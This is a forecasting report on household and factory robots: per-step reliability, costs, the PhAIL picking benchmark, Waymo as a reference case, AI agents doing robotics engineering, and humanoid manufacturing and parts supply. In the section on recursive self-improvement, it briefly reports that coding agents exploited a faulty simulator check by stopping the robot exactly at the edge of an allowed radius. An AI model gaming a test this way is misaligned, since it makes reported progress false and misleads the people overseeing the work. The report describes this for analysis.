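| 99.95% | 99% |

Figure's humanoids finished their household tasks 56% of the time. If each task had 20 steps, the robots succeeded at about 97% of the steps. To finish the tasks 99% of the time, they would have to cut their failure rate per step from 2.9% to 0.05%, almost sixtyfold.

Recovering from failures makes the target much easier to reach. Suppose that a robot succeeds at 95% of steps, notices nine out of ten of its failures, and gets one more try after each failure it notices. Its success rate per step rises to about 99.3%, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 86%. A robot that checks its work can therefore beat a more precise one that doesn't. Retrying doesn't help when a failure can't be undone, such as a broken glass. The calculation also assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first, which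 isn't true if the robot repeats the same bad grasp.

Failures can also be concentrated in particular setups. *Introducing PhAIL*, which describes a test of robots on warehouse picking, reports that Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 completed 22 percentage points less of the work when the external camera was on the opposite side from the bin the robot was picking from, so that the other bin partly blocked the camera's view. A robot may therefore do well for weeks at one station and then fail repeatedly at the next, and an average over both would hide the problem.

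Failures also cost money. Suppose an attempt costs 20 cents and a failure costs an average of $2.50, which covers three minutes of somebody's time and an occasional breakage.

| Success rate | Cost per completed task, ignoring damage and help | Including damage and help |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $0.20 | $0.23 |
| 95% | $0.21 | $0.34 |
| 80% | $0.25 | $0.88 |

Raising reliability from 80% to 95% barely changes the cost in the middle column, but it cuts the full cost by more than half. A forecaster who counts only the cost of attempts will wrongly conclude that unreliable robots are close to profitable.

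### The price of human help

*Introducing PhAIL* also measured how quickly robots moved items from one bin to another and how often a person had to step in. The models it tested, including GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, are older than the leading models of autumn 2026, but few other tests have published figures like these.

| Who did the picking | Items per hour | Time between failures or requests for help |
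|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | |
| Person, steering the robot remotely | 330 | |
| π0.5, the best model | 64 | 4.0 minutes |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 3.9 minutes |

A person operating the robot remotely handled items at a quarter of the speed of a person working by hand, and a model controlling the robot worked at a fifth of the remote operator's speed. Software that only matched the operator would still take four times as long as a person working by hand. Better software might beat the operator, who has to work through a screen and a controller, but some of the fourfold slowdown must come from the arm and its two-fingered gripper.

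The interruptions are a bigger problem than the slow speed. Each robot needs help every four minutes, or 15 times an hour. If each interruption takes a minute, one attendant can look after four robots, which together move 256 items an hour. The attendant could move 1,331 by hand in the same time. To match that, one attendant would have to look after about 21 robots, each needing help no more than once every 21 minutes. That would still save no labor to offset the price of the robots.

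Constant supervision, as in the physical tests of GPT-6 Astra, would cost even more. Watching a robot for 30 minutes at $30 an hour costs $15, 30 times what it costs to pay a person for a one-minute task. A robot that needed this supervision would be too expensive even if the model were free.

Cost comparisons often leave out how much work a robot does relative to a person. Live in the Future's *AGIBOT Shipped Its 10,000th Humanoid Robot* calculates that, before adjusting for efficiency, humanoids priced at $25,000 each cost less than factory workers in every G7 country, but finds that the adjustment changes the comparison. The adjustment divides the robot's hourly cost by its output relative to a person's. A robot that costs $2 an hour and works at 5% of human speed costs $40 for each hour of human work it replaces.

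In October, AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, launched a proposed measure of useful output, the "Worken", that includes this adjustment. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their relative output (温, 2026, *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken*). This is better than counting robots sold. By this measure, π0.5 in the picking test would produce about one hour of human work in a 20-hour day. But the formula doesn't subtract the time people spend helping, and the robot would have needed help about 300 times in those 20 hours.

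Idle time also reduces a robot's output. *What a robot hour actually costs* compares a working station at a Chinese-style data-collection site of 100 robots with the site's total output, and finds that the station produces at five to twenty times the rate of the average robot there. Equipment failures and time spent rebuilding scenes account for part of the difference. Data-collection sites change tasks more often than factories do, but the assumption that a robot will work 20 hours a day still needs evidence.

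### Robots at work in 2026

Robots already do some paid handling work. In February, Rivière and Denain described two that work in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows items at close to human speed in an area people stay out of, and calls for help with the few items it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such systems above 99%, possibly at 99.9%.

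DYNA Robotics' towel folding is also paid work. In a separate trial, the company's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. Rivière and Denain estimate its speed at about 60% of a person's. That seems too high, because the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would have to take about a minute.

The most detailed factory figures come from a tablet production line run by Longcheer Technology in Nanchang, where AGIBOT's robots load tablets into testing equipment and sort them afterwards. AGIBOT (2026) announced in April that the robots had run for over 140 hours, handling up to 310 tablets an hour with a success rate above 99.9% and losing less than 4% of the time to stoppages. Leitech reported that by July AGIBOT was claiming a 99.99% success rate over 105 days, at 80% to 90% of a human worker's efficiency. At 310 tablets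 an hour, a 99.9% success rate means a failure about every three hours, and 99.99% means one about every 32 hours. How many robots one attendant can manage would depend largely on which rate the robots achieve.

These are the manufacturer's own numbers, and they aren't fully consistent. A cycle of 19 to 20 seconds allows only about 185 tablets an hour, so either more than one robot contributed to the 310 or a robot handles more than one tablet per cycle. Leitech gives two different counts of the robots on the line, eight and four. Still, the robots do the same job for weeks on a live production line, which is much stronger evidence than a demonstration.

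Even at this level of reliability, the robots may lose money. Leitech estimates that a humanoid in an electronics factory replaces two workers and saves 140,000 yuan a year, but costs 180,000 yuan a year in depreciation and maintenance, a net loss of 40,000 yuan (about $6,000). If the same robot replaced two workers who each cost $30 an hour, it would save about $120,000 a year and cost about $26,000. Robots could therefore pass the cost milestone in rich countries years before they do in the Chinese factories where many of them now work.

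Figure's best-known run was a demonstration, not paid work. From 14 May, three of its humanoids took turns sorting packages on a livestream. Noqta (2026) reports that they had handled about 249,560 packages when the stream passed 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds, which is close to human speed. In an earlier one-hour demonstration, Figure's robot had been about four times slower than an average worker. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* cautions that the livestream results come from the company's own stream, not an independent test. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* describes mistakes that an outside observer noticed, including packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that the robot knocked off the belt. At one package every 2.9 seconds, an error rate of 1% would leave about 300 packages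 a day for someone to correct.

Other announcements need the same sorting into paid work, pilots and plans:

| Site | What was happening | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese garment factories | Robots from the company Aitu handle soft, slippery fabric | In factories; commercial terms unclear |
| Aeon logistics hub, Japan | More than 90 robots, reportedly at three to four times human productivity | Opened in October 2026 |
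| BMW, Spartanburg and Leipzig | Humanoids on factory tasks | Pilot, expanding in June 2026 |
| Audi | Humanoids on a task that people do a million times a day | Pilot, October 2026 |
| AGCO, Kansas | Agility Robotics' Digit in a farm equipment factory | Commercial contract, starting in 2027 |

People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) covers the garment factories, and eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) covers the BMW tests. The other three come from *The global humanoid robot index* by HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site that also reports that theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the third quarter's growth in humanoid shipments. Robots that greet visitors may earn money, but forecasters can learn little from them about manual work.

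### Self-driving cars as a reference case

Self-driving cars are the best-documented example of a machine going from impressive demonstrations to a paid service in the open world.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | A Carnegie Mellon van steers itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States, while people work the pedals |
| 2005 | Stanford's car Stanley drives 132 miles of desert with nobody aboard and wins a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency |
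| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a service without drivers to the public in Phoenix |
| October 2026 | Waymo has at least 4,000 cars, in 15 US metropolitan areas |

Getting from the desert race to a public service took 15 years. Six years later, Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of human drivers, but it is now growing quickly. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts it at 4,000 to 4,500 cars. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would mean doubling about every six months. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September.

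Waymo's cars also show that costs continue after a service starts. Nearly half of their miles in California carry no passenger, so the fare for each paid mile has to cover the cost of driving almost two. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds that a larger fleet will need more remote operators.

The main reason to expect robots to progress faster than self-driving cars is that their mistakes are less often fatal. American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did better, a self-driving car company would need about 240 million miles without a death. Showing with the same confidence that a robot folds more than 99% of napkins correctly would take about 300 successes in a row, which DYNA's robot could attempt in under nine hours. A factory can also fence the robot off, simplify its task and stop the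 line when something goes wrong, whereas a car can't always stop safely in traffic.

But driving is in some ways easier than handling objects. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. A driving system mostly controls steering, acceleration and braking, while a dexterous hand has about 20 separate movements to coordinate. Roads also have shared rules and markings, whereas every kitchen is arranged differently. Cars needed no new hardware to steer, accelerate or brake, but robot hands still wear out.

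Homes combine the difficulties of both. A badly folded shirt does no harm, and Rivière and Denain think a robot that did laundry and cleaning with better than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. But a 60 kg humanoid can fall on a child or leave a burner on. Such accidents would be rare, so showing that a robot causes few enough of them could take millions of hours, much as it did for cars. A light, slow machine on wheels would need less evidence of safety.

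Safety can't be the whole explanation for the 15 years, because folding towels poses little danger and took about as long. In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had a robot fold towels it had never seen, at more than 20 minutes each. Robots did not fold towels for paying customers on a large scale until around 2025. For most of that time the software was too slow and too narrow, and it has since improved far faster than in the 2010s. A forecaster can therefore expect a delay much shorter than 15 years for a fenced-off factory job, though 15 years is still a reasonable slow case for a humanoid working unsupervised in a family home.

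## AI that does robotics engineering

AI could shorten these delays by doing some of the work of the engineers who build and program robots, even if it never controls a robot itself. So far there is good evidence that it can connect to robots, write training code and debug short tasks. It has done much worse on a long household job, and nobody has shown that it can speed up the development of a new robot hand.

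### Project Fetch

In August 2025 Anthropic ran the first phase of Project Fetch. Ilie and colleagues randomly divided eight Anthropic researchers with little robotics experience into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet. Each team had one day to work with a robot dog and a beach ball. The teams began by steering the dog to the ball with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the dog's camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), write a control program, and make the dog find and fetch the ball by itself.

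The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot dog. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest of several connection methods, and got no further until the organisers offered a hint. But once the team without Claude had a video feed, it wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude, which produced nine times as much code and spent some of the day on side projects. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself.

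There were only two teams, so some of the difference may have come from who was on them. The volunteers also used Claude every day at work, so working without it probably slowed them more than it would slow other programmers.

Before the experiment, the organisers checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, and it couldn't even connect to the robot dog. In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands.

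| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | Lines of code written |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone, in three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was 19 times faster than the team that used Claude, but that team consisted of beginners, and an experienced roboticist would have worked faster than they did. Opus also failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot dog behind the ball but couldn't control the nudges meant to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. The tasks that Opus finished in minutes were mostly ordinary programming, whereas fetching required watching where the ball rolled and correcting the next push. None of the tasks required Opus to develop a policy for moving the dog's legs.

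### Rewards and simulators

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, the formula that scores what the robot does. An engineer who wants a robot hand to spin a pen might award points for rotation and subtract points for drops, then find that the policy scores well by doing something useless. Each time the engineer corrects the formula, they have to run the training again.

In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 wrote reward functions, a simulator trained policies with them, and GPT-4 used the training results to write better ones. Its rewards did at least as well as human-written ones on every task in one simulated set and on 15 of 20 tasks for robot hands. Most of its rewards had little in common with the human-written ones. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, also matched or beat the human-written rewards on most tasks in the first set.

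Models could write reward functions for robots three years ago, and household robots still didn't arrive, which suggests that writing them wasn't the main obstacle. By July 2026, models in tests by Berman and colleagues were also designing the networks and running the training.

General models have also begun to build simulated environments. 机器之心 describes a September 2026 demonstration in which Lingxiao Guo gave GPT-6 Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot. The model worked out the camera positions, rebuilt the scene in the MuJoCo simulator and estimated its physical properties, so that Guo could replay the robot's movements there. This was a single demonstration posted online, and it didn't measure how closely the simulated objects behaved like the real ones. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate simulated environments and training data, and thinks this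 might speed up the field significantly.

### Robots that improve their own programs

A more ambitious idea is to let an AI run the whole cycle of trying a task, working out what went wrong and rewriting the program. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* by Cai and colleagues reports simulated tests that included a limited version of this. GPT-6 Astra prepared its notes and programs mostly from demonstrations, but for the navigation benchmarks it learned from its own practice. For the simulated humanoid tasks, preparation took about 90 minutes per task and cost roughly $8, using the researchers' rule of thumb of $1 per million tokens. Among the attempts that succeeded both with and without preparation, preparing cut the average number of steps from 377 to 210.

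The notes stayed fixed once testing began, so the model didn't learn from one test to the next. Cai and colleagues used this method only in simulation. On the physical robot with dexterous hands, the model's own grasping code still failed after the model summarised its mistakes and a person gave it a hint.

In November, *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) ran the full cycle on a pair of physical robot arms. One coding agent chose the approach and decided when to abandon it. Another wrote the program, ran it on the arms, examined the recordings and revised the code. The two agents shared a store containing facts about the robot, records of past failures and pieces of working code. Each finished program could run without a language model.

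The agents produced working programs for seven of eight tasks. They first succeeded at collecting blocks in a bowl after 1.5 hours, and at pushing a T-shaped block into position after 45 hours. The programs kept improving after their first success. The time to stack and unstack five blocks fell from 285 to 156 seconds, and the success rate rose from 88.7% to 98.7%. When GPT-6 Astra chose every movement itself, stacking and tic-tac-toe took about ten times as long as with the finished programs.

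The eighth task was inserting an Ethernet plug. After ten days, the agents still had no program that could do it unaided. All four scripted attempts failed, but 10 of 17 attempts succeeded when GPT-6 Astra checked the robot's progress between stages.

The paper's headline success rate of 91.1% is an average over attempts by many versions of each program, so it doesn't measure how reliable any finished program is. Its other headline figure is an average of about 84% across five groups of tasks on the RoboDojo benchmark. But three of those groups scored 74%, 56% and 41%, so the average couldn't exceed about 74% even if the other two scored 100%. People occasionally helped the agents, for instance by suggesting an image-recognition model that one had overlooked.

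*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) reports a much worse result. Over 123 rounds and several weeks, coding agents tried to get a simulated robot to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. They could rewrite the robot's skills and install new vision models. They noticed that the condiments were out of view and gave the robot a way to search for them. Many of their changes passed physical tests in the simulator, but the robot never completed the task.

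Wang blames the set-up more than the agents. When a program fails a software test, the test usually shows what went wrong, the programmer can fix it by editing code, and rerunning the test takes almost no time or effort. None of this held reliably for the robot. Its vision models could find shelves but couldn't identify the top one, and the agents tried to compensate by writing about three thousand lines of geometric rules. One faulty test counted the robot as close enough anywhere within a certain radius of an object, and the agents learned to stop it exactly at the edge. People had to repair the testing software about twice for every change the agents got accepted.

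All of this happened in a simulator, so slow hardware can't explain the failure. Weaker models did the first 75 rounds, but GPT-6 Astra did the rest and fared no better on the fridge task. The length of the task seems to matter more. The task took about fifteen steps and most attempts failed early, so the agents rarely got to practise the later steps. The *PyRUA-REAL* agents had shorter tabletop tasks and could also correct a faulty check themselves, whereas Wang left those corrections to people.

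Other developers are working on diagnosing failures. *RoboRSI* (2026) traces each failure to the earliest skill that went wrong, repairs it, and tests the repair on recent tasks before reusing it. In *RoboEvo²* (2026), GPT-6 Astra uses the particular failure and camera images from the attempt to revise the skill programs.

### How much faster development could go

These results cover only some of the work involved in developing a robot.

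| Task | What it mainly needs | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to sensors and motors | Software | Has done it in minutes |
| Write reward functions | Software | Has matched people on most tasks since 2023 |
| Build a simulated copy of a room | Software and some real measurements | Has done it in demonstrations |
| Debug a skill on a robot | Physical trials | Has done it in 1.5 to 45 hours on simple tasks |
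| Measure reliability in unfamiliar homes | Physical trials | Could plan the trials and analyse the results |
| Find out how long a hand lasts | Physical trials | Could predict where it will wear |
| Make a stronger finger or a better skin | New parts | Could suggest materials and layouts |

Speeding up one part of a project can save at most the time that part takes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If software work takes a share *p* of development time and AI makes that work *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

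If software takes 60% of the time in a robotics project and AI makes that work ten times faster, the software takes 6% of the original time and everything else still takes 40%. The project therefore takes 46% as long, which makes it about 2.2 times faster. A five-year project would take about 28 months. Even if the software took no time, the project would still take two years.

| Software's share of development time | Speed-up if software is ten times faster | Speed-up if software takes no time |
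|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The 60% is an assumption, and the true share changes as a project goes on. In one stage of the *PyRUA-REAL* experiment, the agents typically needed 3.4 minutes between getting a result and starting the next physical trial. Their final program for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle took about 13 minutes to run. With those figures, software work would take a fifth of each cycle, and instant programming would make the cycle only about 1.3 times faster.

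### Whether more intelligence is enough

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects to predictions that very powerful AI would quickly "solve robotics". An AI that improves other AI systems can test its ideas entirely on a computer, but testing whether a new algorithm makes a robot better requires running the robot, which is slow and expensive. Rapid progress in AI research therefore doesn't guarantee equally rapid progress in robotics.

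The essay also argues that hardware limits robots. Even if AI produced a perfect simulator and the best possible learning algorithm, robots would still have today's hands. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, while the Shadow hand, which its maker calls the world's most advanced five-fingered robot hand, can lift 4 kg. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is funding work on artificial muscles, electronic skin and replacements for gearboxes. AI could help choose the materials, but someone still has to make each part and test whether it survives a month of heavy use.

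(Some of the essay's figures show their age. Its examples of robot hands have 17 and 94 touch sensors, far fewer than the MIDAS Hand.)

One reader replied, much as Tedrake and Binder argue, that people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could too. This argument doesn't apply to jobs that today's robot hands can't do.

A better reply for the engineering route is that AI can reduce the physical work too. Inference Magazine accepts that AI could help build better simulators, and every trial that moves into a simulator saves time on a real robot. How many trials can move depends on the job. Cai and colleagues note that simulators have predicted real results for short tabletop tasks but not for long household ones, and simulations of physical contact are still unreliable. Simulation therefore saves the most time on jobs that robots already do fairly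 well.

Parallel fleets let developers run many physical trials at once. Ten robots could have done the 45 hours of work on the T-shaped block in under five hours if the trials had been independent, but each revision depends on the result of the last, so the saving would be smaller. Fleets help more with measuring reliability, because 30 robots folding ten napkins each provide as much information as one robot folding 300. A fleet doesn't guarantee progress, though. Google once had an "arm farm" of robots practising around the clock and closed it.

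AI can also learn more from each trial when experiments are better designed. In simulation, Wang, Bi and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra revise its programs five times. The programs succeeded 15.3% of the time when the model received only basic reports of each outcome, and 54.2% when it also received video and data on joint movements. Access to skills from earlier tasks raised success on eight new tasks from 21.3% to 40.0%. *RSI-Anything* (2026), which isn't specific to robots, chooses which changes to try by using a model to predict their effects.

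Extra planning can also waste time. In *PyRUA-REAL*, when a third agent had to approve each program before a physical trial, the typical wait between trials was 16.9 minutes instead of 3.4. In 45 hours under this rule, the agents never got a Hanoi disk onto its peg. Without the rule, they succeeded within three hours of their first grasping test, although they may have benefited from the earlier work.

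Suppose software takes 60% of development time, physical trials 25%, and new parts 15%. If AI made the software work ten times faster and the trials five times faster, the project would take 26% of the original time, a speed-up of 3.8 times. New parts would then take up more than half of the remaining time.

For robot parts, development time depends more on the number of prototypes than on how fast AI can design them. A new hand might need six prototypes, each taking two weeks to design, four to manufacture and four to test for wear, for a total of 60 weeks. Instant design would cut that to 48 weeks, but a model good enough to halve the number of prototypes would cut it to 30, even if it designed no faster.

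A job that existing robot hands can do needs no new parts, so under the same assumptions its development would go almost eight times faster. AI engineering should therefore help much sooner with jobs that a person can already do by remote-controlling a robot.

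## How fast robots can be manufactured

Once the software works, the number of robots limits how much work they can do. By one firm's count, manufacturers shipped only about 54,000 humanoids from January 2025 through September 2026.

### Current output

The count comes from the market research firm Counterpoint Research. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) both cite Counterpoint for shipments of more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters. These figures match the first-half total of just over 22,000 that Counterpoint Research (2026) published in August. HumanoidMegaHub reports a 45% rise for the quarter, which also fits if the comparison is with the first half's average of about 11,000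 a quarter.

The news reports confirm that Counterpoint produced the number, but not that the number is right. Other counts differ a good deal:

| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | Over 13,000 | |
| Smart Analytics Global | | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | | Over 30,000 |

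Omdia's figure comes from Fortune (2026), and Counterpoint's 2025 figure comes from its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. IDC's figures come from IDC (2026) and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The lowest and highest first-half counts come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The firms may disagree about what counts as a humanoid. According to The Robot Report, the 15,000th robot built by AGIBOT, the largest maker, was a humanoid torso on wheels.

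If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000. TechNode (2026) cites a forecast of 60,000. The calculations below start from a rough figure of 55,000 a year.

### Counting in doublings

To estimate how long it will take to reach a production target, a forecaster can divide the target by current output, convert the ratio to doublings, and multiply by the doubling time. Ten million humanoids a year is about 182 times the current 55,000, or 7.5 doublings. At ten million a year, factories would need less than nine months to build one robot for each of the 7 million American jobs the Metaculus forecaster had in mind.

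| Target output per year | Doublings from 55,000 | Time at one doubling a year | Time at two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 million | 4.2 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 million | 7.5 | 7.5 years | 3.8 years |

The disagreement over shipments matters far less than the pace of growth. The highest first-half count is 1.6 times the lowest, a difference of about two-thirds of a doubling, or eight months at one doubling a year. Halving that pace would delay reaching the ten-million target by nearly four years.

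Annual output grew from 16,000 robots to about 55,000 in the past year, or 1.8 doublings. At that pace it would reach ten million in about four years. IDC expects much slower growth, to about 510,000 a year by 2030. That is one doubling every 15 months, and at that pace output would take more than nine years to reach ten million. Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports a similar forecast from Morgan Stanley, of 446,000 a year in China alone by 2030. Such forecasts have recently been too low. In June, according to Fortune, Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 for the whole of 2026, but Chinese makers had probably passed that figure by September.

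### What a breakthrough would do to production

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière assume that buyers would want as many capable robots as they could get and that ordinary engineers and managers would run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that help build robots. They base their estimates on past production surges, factory construction times, and the supply of parts.

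The table gives their estimates for each type of robot. The last two columns assume that the surge in demand begins at the end of 2027.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Clearly achievable by end of 2030, per year | More ambitious but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
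| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | No estimate | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No estimate | No estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoid production will keep doubling every six months. At that rate, factories would be making about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity.

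#### Past surges

For each historical case, Denain and Rivière compared how much output multiplied per year before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column here shows the ratio of the two figures.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
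| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range of the most comparable cases. In their scenario, humanoid output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and is growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Multiplying that growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 for the surge raises it to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years of such growth, output would be roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

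Denain and Rivière's range leaves out the rubber and drone cases. The drone figure would lower the result to about 5 million, while the rubber figure would raise it to over 300 million, which nobody could build. They say they don't know whether wartime examples are too optimistic or too pessimistic. The examples could be too pessimistic because the market for robot workers could be far larger than the market for tanks, or too optimistic because a government at war can order a car company to stop making cars.

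The scenario's starting point looks reasonable so far. Humanoids were produced at a rate of 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that rate would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

#### Factories

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a plant takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. In the West, converting an existing car plant is quicker than building a new one. Ford refitted its Louisville plant for electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and HumanoidMegaHub reports that Tesla is converting its car plant in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid.

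Building ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or around 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take 40,000 workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them, most of whom could train during construction. The car industry already operates at this scale.

The floor-area estimate depends on an untested assumption about how many robots a factory can make per square foot. Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot factory in Oregon has a target of 10,000 robots a year, which Denain and Rivière lower to 6,000 for their estimate. The factory currently makes 150 to 500 a year. At 500, making ten million robots a year would require 1.4 billion square feet. Car plants achieve about the output per square foot that Denain and Rivière assume, so their lower floor-area estimate is believable for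 a mature factory, but probably not for one in its first year.

#### Parts

One analysis divided the world's annual output of each part by the number in a robot to find which part would run out first. Factories make about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year of the required precision, and a humanoid needs about six, so existing supply would cover at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and fewer in practice because other industries want gearboxes too. Existing expansion plans would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, and an all-out effort would support 5 to 15 million.

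Forecasts based on factory capacity and parts supply are lower than those based on past production surges. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. Making more than 15 million robots a year would require unusually good luck with gearboxes, and probably simpler robot hands.

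### Which parts could run short

An actuator moves a joint and usually combines a motor with a gearbox or a screw. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. The motors are plentiful because electric cars use similar ones. Denain and Rivière calculate that existing motor output would supply about 4.5 million humanoids a year.

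**Precision screws** are scarcer. A planetary roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a powerful straight push, and current output is enough for about 1.5 million humanoids. Few companies make them, and McKinsey sees little scope for substitutes under heavy loads. A designer can avoid screws by putting a rotary motor at every joint, but the robot then needs more gearboxes. China depends on imports for some of the parts that are hardest to make. According to Humanoid.guide's *China humanoid robotics scales as policy and factories align*, European and Japanese companies supply 90% of the special ball screws robots use for precise positioning. *The Body Problem* cites a US government commission's finding that China imports about 70% of its precision actuators.

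The United States imports many of the machines that make robot parts. In *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, Sun (2026) could not confirm that any American company builds small gear grinders in volume. A US company that wanted to make its own gearboxes would probably have to import the grinders first.

**Gearboxes** let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. Denain and Rivière expect planetary and cycloidal gearboxes to run short first, while McKinsey worries more about strain-wave gearboxes, the compact type used in wrists, but they are measuring different things. Factories already make about 12 million strain-wave gearboxes a year, enough for a million humanoids, but McKinsey thinks few companies can make them well and that new capacity takes a long time to qualify. Cycloidal gearboxes can replace strain-wave ones in some joints. Denain and Rivière are more hopeful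 because gearboxes don't require clean rooms and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding at low margins.

**Rare-earth magnets** make motors strong for their weight. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of permanent magnets for motors at 90%, with Japan and the US at 3% each. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. This requirement remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China announced wider controls in October 2025 but has suspended them, and it recently extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

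Motors without permanent magnets exist, but they are usually heavier for the same force, which matters more in a robot arm than in a factory pump. Robot makers don't seem to be working much on reducing their need for rare earths. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* reports that only 64 of about 530,000 patents on actuators and motion control cover a leading technique for using less rare earth in magnets. None of the ten companies and institutions that file the most patents on reducing rare earths makes humanoids. Chinese export controls would slow foreign robot makers much more than Chinese ones, so their main effect would probably be on where robots are made.

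**Batteries** are not a serious limit. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of them a year, and ten million humanoids with 2 kilowatt-hours each would use 1% of that. Chinese companies lead the industry, but South Korean and Japanese companies also make cells on a large scale. China's suspended October export controls cover some battery technology and graphite, so they could still raise costs outside China if they resumed.

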